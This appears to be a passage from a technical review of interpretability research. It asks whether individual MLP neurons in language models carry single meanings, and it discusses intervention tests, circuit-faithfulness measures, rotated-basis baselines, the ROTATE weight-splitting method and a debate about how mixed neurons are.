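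A baseline that Bills and colleagues used in 2023 could provide a simple measure of abstractness. Atkinson and Feucht describe it as a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token and predicts that average wherever the token occurs. The table would predict the "Stark" feature almost perfectly, so an explanation of that feature could add next to nothing. If a neuron responds to "bank" when it means a riverside but not a business, an explanation that captures this distinction would add a lot. Scoring neurons and random directions by how much their explanations improve on the table would stop single-token patterns from raising either score, in both small and large models.

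## Tests of the neuron basis that do not use explanation scores

A neuron can get a low explanation score because it has no single meaning, or because the explainer described it badly. Experiments that change a network's activations or decompose its weights can help distinguish these cases.

### GPT-4's explanations under intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues treat each of GPT-4's explanations as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and nothing else. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the explanation. A neuron explained as "days of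 the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The precision of 64 per cent and recall of 50 per cent give an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4 had learned something about these neurons. But groups of other neurons carried much of the same information. Huang and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of neurons to predict whether a word or phrase fitted an explanation. A single neuron chosen by its explanation scored 0.60, and one chosen at random scored 0.29. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. A rule that always answers "yes" gets 0.67 if half the test strings fit, so F1 is a generous measure here.

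The interventions test whether the network uses the information. For example, the model receives the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers give some of its neurons the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The tasks involved numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, which together cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations. The researchers replaced the values of between 1 and 100 per cent of a layer's neurons, choosing the neurons at random, by GPT-4's explanations and scores, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens.

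Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did better than random but still far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activations fitted best (1,280 neurons) accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, and no task depended on just one neuron.

This result is stronger evidence against the explanations than against the neurons, because the layers did contain neurons that affected the answer, and selecting neurons by their activations found them where selecting by explanations did not. The activation method had an advantage because it used the test inputs, but the difference was large. An explanation score therefore depends on the explanation's wording, the simulator and the choice of text as well as on the neuron. More than 30 per cent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to",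 as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", and a simulator that interprets this broadly will give a different score from one that interprets it narrowly.

The experiment doesn't show whether neurons are better units than other directions. Replacing a whole layer has the same effect in any rotated basis, because the layer ends up with the same vector. The basis matters only when part of the layer is replaced, and Huang and colleagues tried partial replacements only with neurons.

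### MLP outputs and MLP activations

Without using explanations, Arora and colleagues measured how few units are needed to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. They argue that earlier work of this kind underrated neurons because it used the wrong numbers.

An MLP layer's neurons are its activations h, and the layer adds its outputs W₂h to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 activations and 4,096 outputs. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on it separately, so there is no architectural reason for features to line up with it. Earlier studies that found SAE features much better than "neurons" for tracing circuits treated the outputs as neurons, so their baseline was closer to an arbitrary set of axes than to the privileged basis of activations.

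The main task was choosing between verb forms such as "has" and "have" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences for selecting units and 40 for testing them. The two sentences in a pair, x and x′, differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. Each unit v gets an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on the choice:

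attribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, measured as a difference in logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities). The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues also used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers when computing the gradient, which makes the estimate less noisy.

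They then kept the units with the highest attributions, set all the others to their average activations, and measured faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

The subscripts stand for the model with only the selected units intact, with no units intact, and with all units intact. In an invented example, if the preference is 4 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully averaged model, and 3.65 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.9. A second measure, completeness, averages the selected units instead and should be close to zero.

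With integrated gradients, neuron activations needed far smaller circuits than outputs did, but somewhat larger ones than SAE features. RelP closed the gap with SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Activations also outperformed outputs in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

### What a rotated basis would add

Arora and colleagues compared activations with outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream and SAE features, but not with a rotated version of the activations. The activations' advantage over outputs could therefore have causes other than the neuron basis. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5 times as many activations as outputs. The outputs with the highest attributions were also mostly in the last two layers, while the best neurons were spread through the network.

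A random rotation R of h would keep the layer and the number of units the same, and testing it would take little compute. Let Δ be the change in a layer's activations between the two sentences and g the gradient. Neuron i has attribution Δᵢgᵢ, and axis i of the rotated basis has (RΔ)ᵢ(Rg)ᵢ. Both sets add up to Δ · g because rotations preserve dot products, so they differ only in how the total is spread across units. If Δ = (2, 0) and g = (3, 1), one neuron accounts for the whole total of 6. After a 45-degree rotation, Δ becomes (1.41, 1.41) and g becomes (1.41, 2.83), so the total is split between two axes with attributions of 2 and 4.

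Neurons would probably do better than rotated axes in this comparison, though perhaps only because most neurons hardly change between the two sentences. Those neurons add almost nothing to the total, whether or not they have a clear meaning, whereas a rotation spreads the change over every axis. A better result for neurons would show that they are efficient for tracing effects, but not that each neuron has one meaning.

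Control by a few units does not prove that a basis is privileged. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) made models perform tasks such as translating from English to French by adjusting a few coordinates of the attention heads' outputs. Across 12 tasks and three models, 1 to 64 coordinates, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, were typically enough. Yet no nonlinear function acts on these coordinates separately, and the neighbouring matrices could absorb a rotation within each head. But Ernst and colleagues also optimised how much to adjust each coordinate. This makes it easier to succeed with a few units than in the test by Arora and colleagues, which kept the selected neurons at their natural values.

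Random neurons are a weak control because selected neurons can affect the model much more than random ones without appearing to carry information specific to the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yet replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they supplied a constant signal that the model needed and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. Arora and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their main tests replace activations with averages instead of zeros.

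There may also be more than one small circuit for the same behavior. In another experiment, Yavuz used questions that need two steps of reasoning, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba". This method made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference.

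Some evidence suggests that training makes circuits smaller. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to follow verb agreement through the training of Pythia models. Pythia-1B had learned the task by step 2,000. It needed 42 neurons at the subject's position at step 8,000 and only 21 at step 18,000, all among the original 42. The number rose to 41 at step 50,000, so the decline wasn't steady. In the final model, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the signal. The activation function was there from the start, so the architecture alone can't explain the change.

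### Splitting one neuron's weights

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) looked for several concepts inside a single neuron. A neuron reads from the residual stream and writes back to it through vectors of weights. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output vocabulary matrix gives one number per token, which measures how strongly the vector is linked to that token. The distribution of these numbers has high kurtosis if only a few tokens have extreme values. In two Llama-2-era models, neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept mostly had higher kurtosis than random neurons from the same layers.

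Their method, ROTATE, starts from w and searches for a nearby vector v with high kurtosis by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favours vectors linked to a few tokens, and the rest keeps v close to the original weights. After each search, ROTATE hides the tokens that stood out and starts again. Fifty searches produce up to 50 "vocabulary channels" for each weight vector. ROTATE keeps each neuron and splits its weights into directions in the residual stream. Despite its name, it therefore doesn't compare neurons with a rotated basis, which would mix the neurons in a layer.

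ROTATE can help explain neurons such as one in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations are positive on technical text about negation and plus or minus signs, and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found one input channel for "negative" and another for "until". It also found matching output channels, through which the neuron promotes words about polarity when its activation is positive and words about waiting when it is negative.

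Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. To measure completeness, they gave a judge a text that strongly activated the neuron and asked it to pick the right channel's description from five. The ranges below cover all four layers.

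| Units | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 0.46–0.71 | 0.49–0.60 |
| SAE features closest to the neuron's weights | 0.33–0.49 | 0.36–0.49 |
| Random baseline | 0.17–0.25 | 0.20 |

The faithfulness test is fairly easy to pass. With enough texts, almost any neuron's average activation will differ between two kinds of text, and about half the time the difference will have the predicted sign. This may be why the random baseline is well above the 5 per cent expected from the significance level.

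Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights almost eliminated the neuron's activation on the texts assigned to that channel and left its activation on other texts largely unchanged. This result follows partly from how the texts were sorted. If v has length one, removing it reduces w · x by (w · v)(v · x), and each text had been assigned to the channel with the largest v · x. In a similar test on the output weights, the model was prompted to put those weights into words. A channel's own tokens appeared 87 to 90 per cent less often when that channel was removed, but 14 to 24 per cent more often when a different channel was removed.

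The random baselines are chance levels or channels from other neurons, not random directions. ROTATE could probably split a random vector too, because if v is close to w, text that aligns with v will tend to raise w · x, whether w is a neuron's weights or an arbitrary direction. The results are good evidence that a neuron's behaviour has separable parts. Running ROTATE on random vectors of the same length would show whether neurons have fewer parts, or clearer ones, than an arbitrary direction.

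Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions into a longer description of each neuron and compared it with Transluce's. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge preferred the combined description 63 to 69 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that explanations based on the strongest activations miss some of what a neuron responds to. But the judge saw only text that activated the neuron, so the test did not penalize descriptions that were too broad.

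### Few neurons per feature, many features per neuron

Small circuits are compatible with low explanation scores. A circuit can be small if each feature uses few neurons, but an explanation of a neuron can't score well if that neuron is used by many features that are hard to describe together.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 1,000 independent features of equal variance, with each feature spread evenly over ten neurons. Tracing one feature requires only ten neurons, but each neuron takes part in about 100 features. A perfect explanation of one of those features would have a correlation of 1/√100 = 0.1 with the neuron's activity. For a random direction, the formula for the best match among 1,000 features gives a correlation of about 0.12. The neuron gap would therefore be close to zero even though every feature had a small circuit.

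Task sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" also contain few of those 100 features, so a neuron with many roles can behave as if it had only one. Scoring on ordinary text reveals its other roles.

Arora and colleagues studied addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B and found, for each possible last digit of the answer, at least one neuron whose attribution separated that digit well from the rest, in some cases almost perfectly. The neurons' automatic descriptions mostly missed this role and mentioned numbers or dates in general. One neuron strongly associated with answers ending in 7 had a description about years in texts on US presidents and history. That description may well fit the neuron's strongest activations on web text, but it would be little help to someone studying arithmetic.

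Other neurons have descriptions that do fit their effects. One was described as responding to "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 questions by changing only this neuron's activation. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron, but they used different tasks and a much older model, GPT-2 XL.

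Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original GPT-2 study and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay that neurons are less mixed than they seem, because many apparently unrelated meanings stem from one central concept. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. For the larger Qwen3-32B, he puts the share at about 90 per cent, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

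According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Even if these count as one meaning, a short explanation could easily leave some of them out and score badly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 2023 figure of 1.7 per cent of neurons is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent figure. The 1.7 per cent matches the share of GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations accounted for more than half the variance in their activity, a much stricter test than having one main meaning.

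Cammarata's percentages also need a baseline from random directions, judged by the same standard, because the annotators in the BERT experiment found patterns about as often for random directions as for single coordinates.
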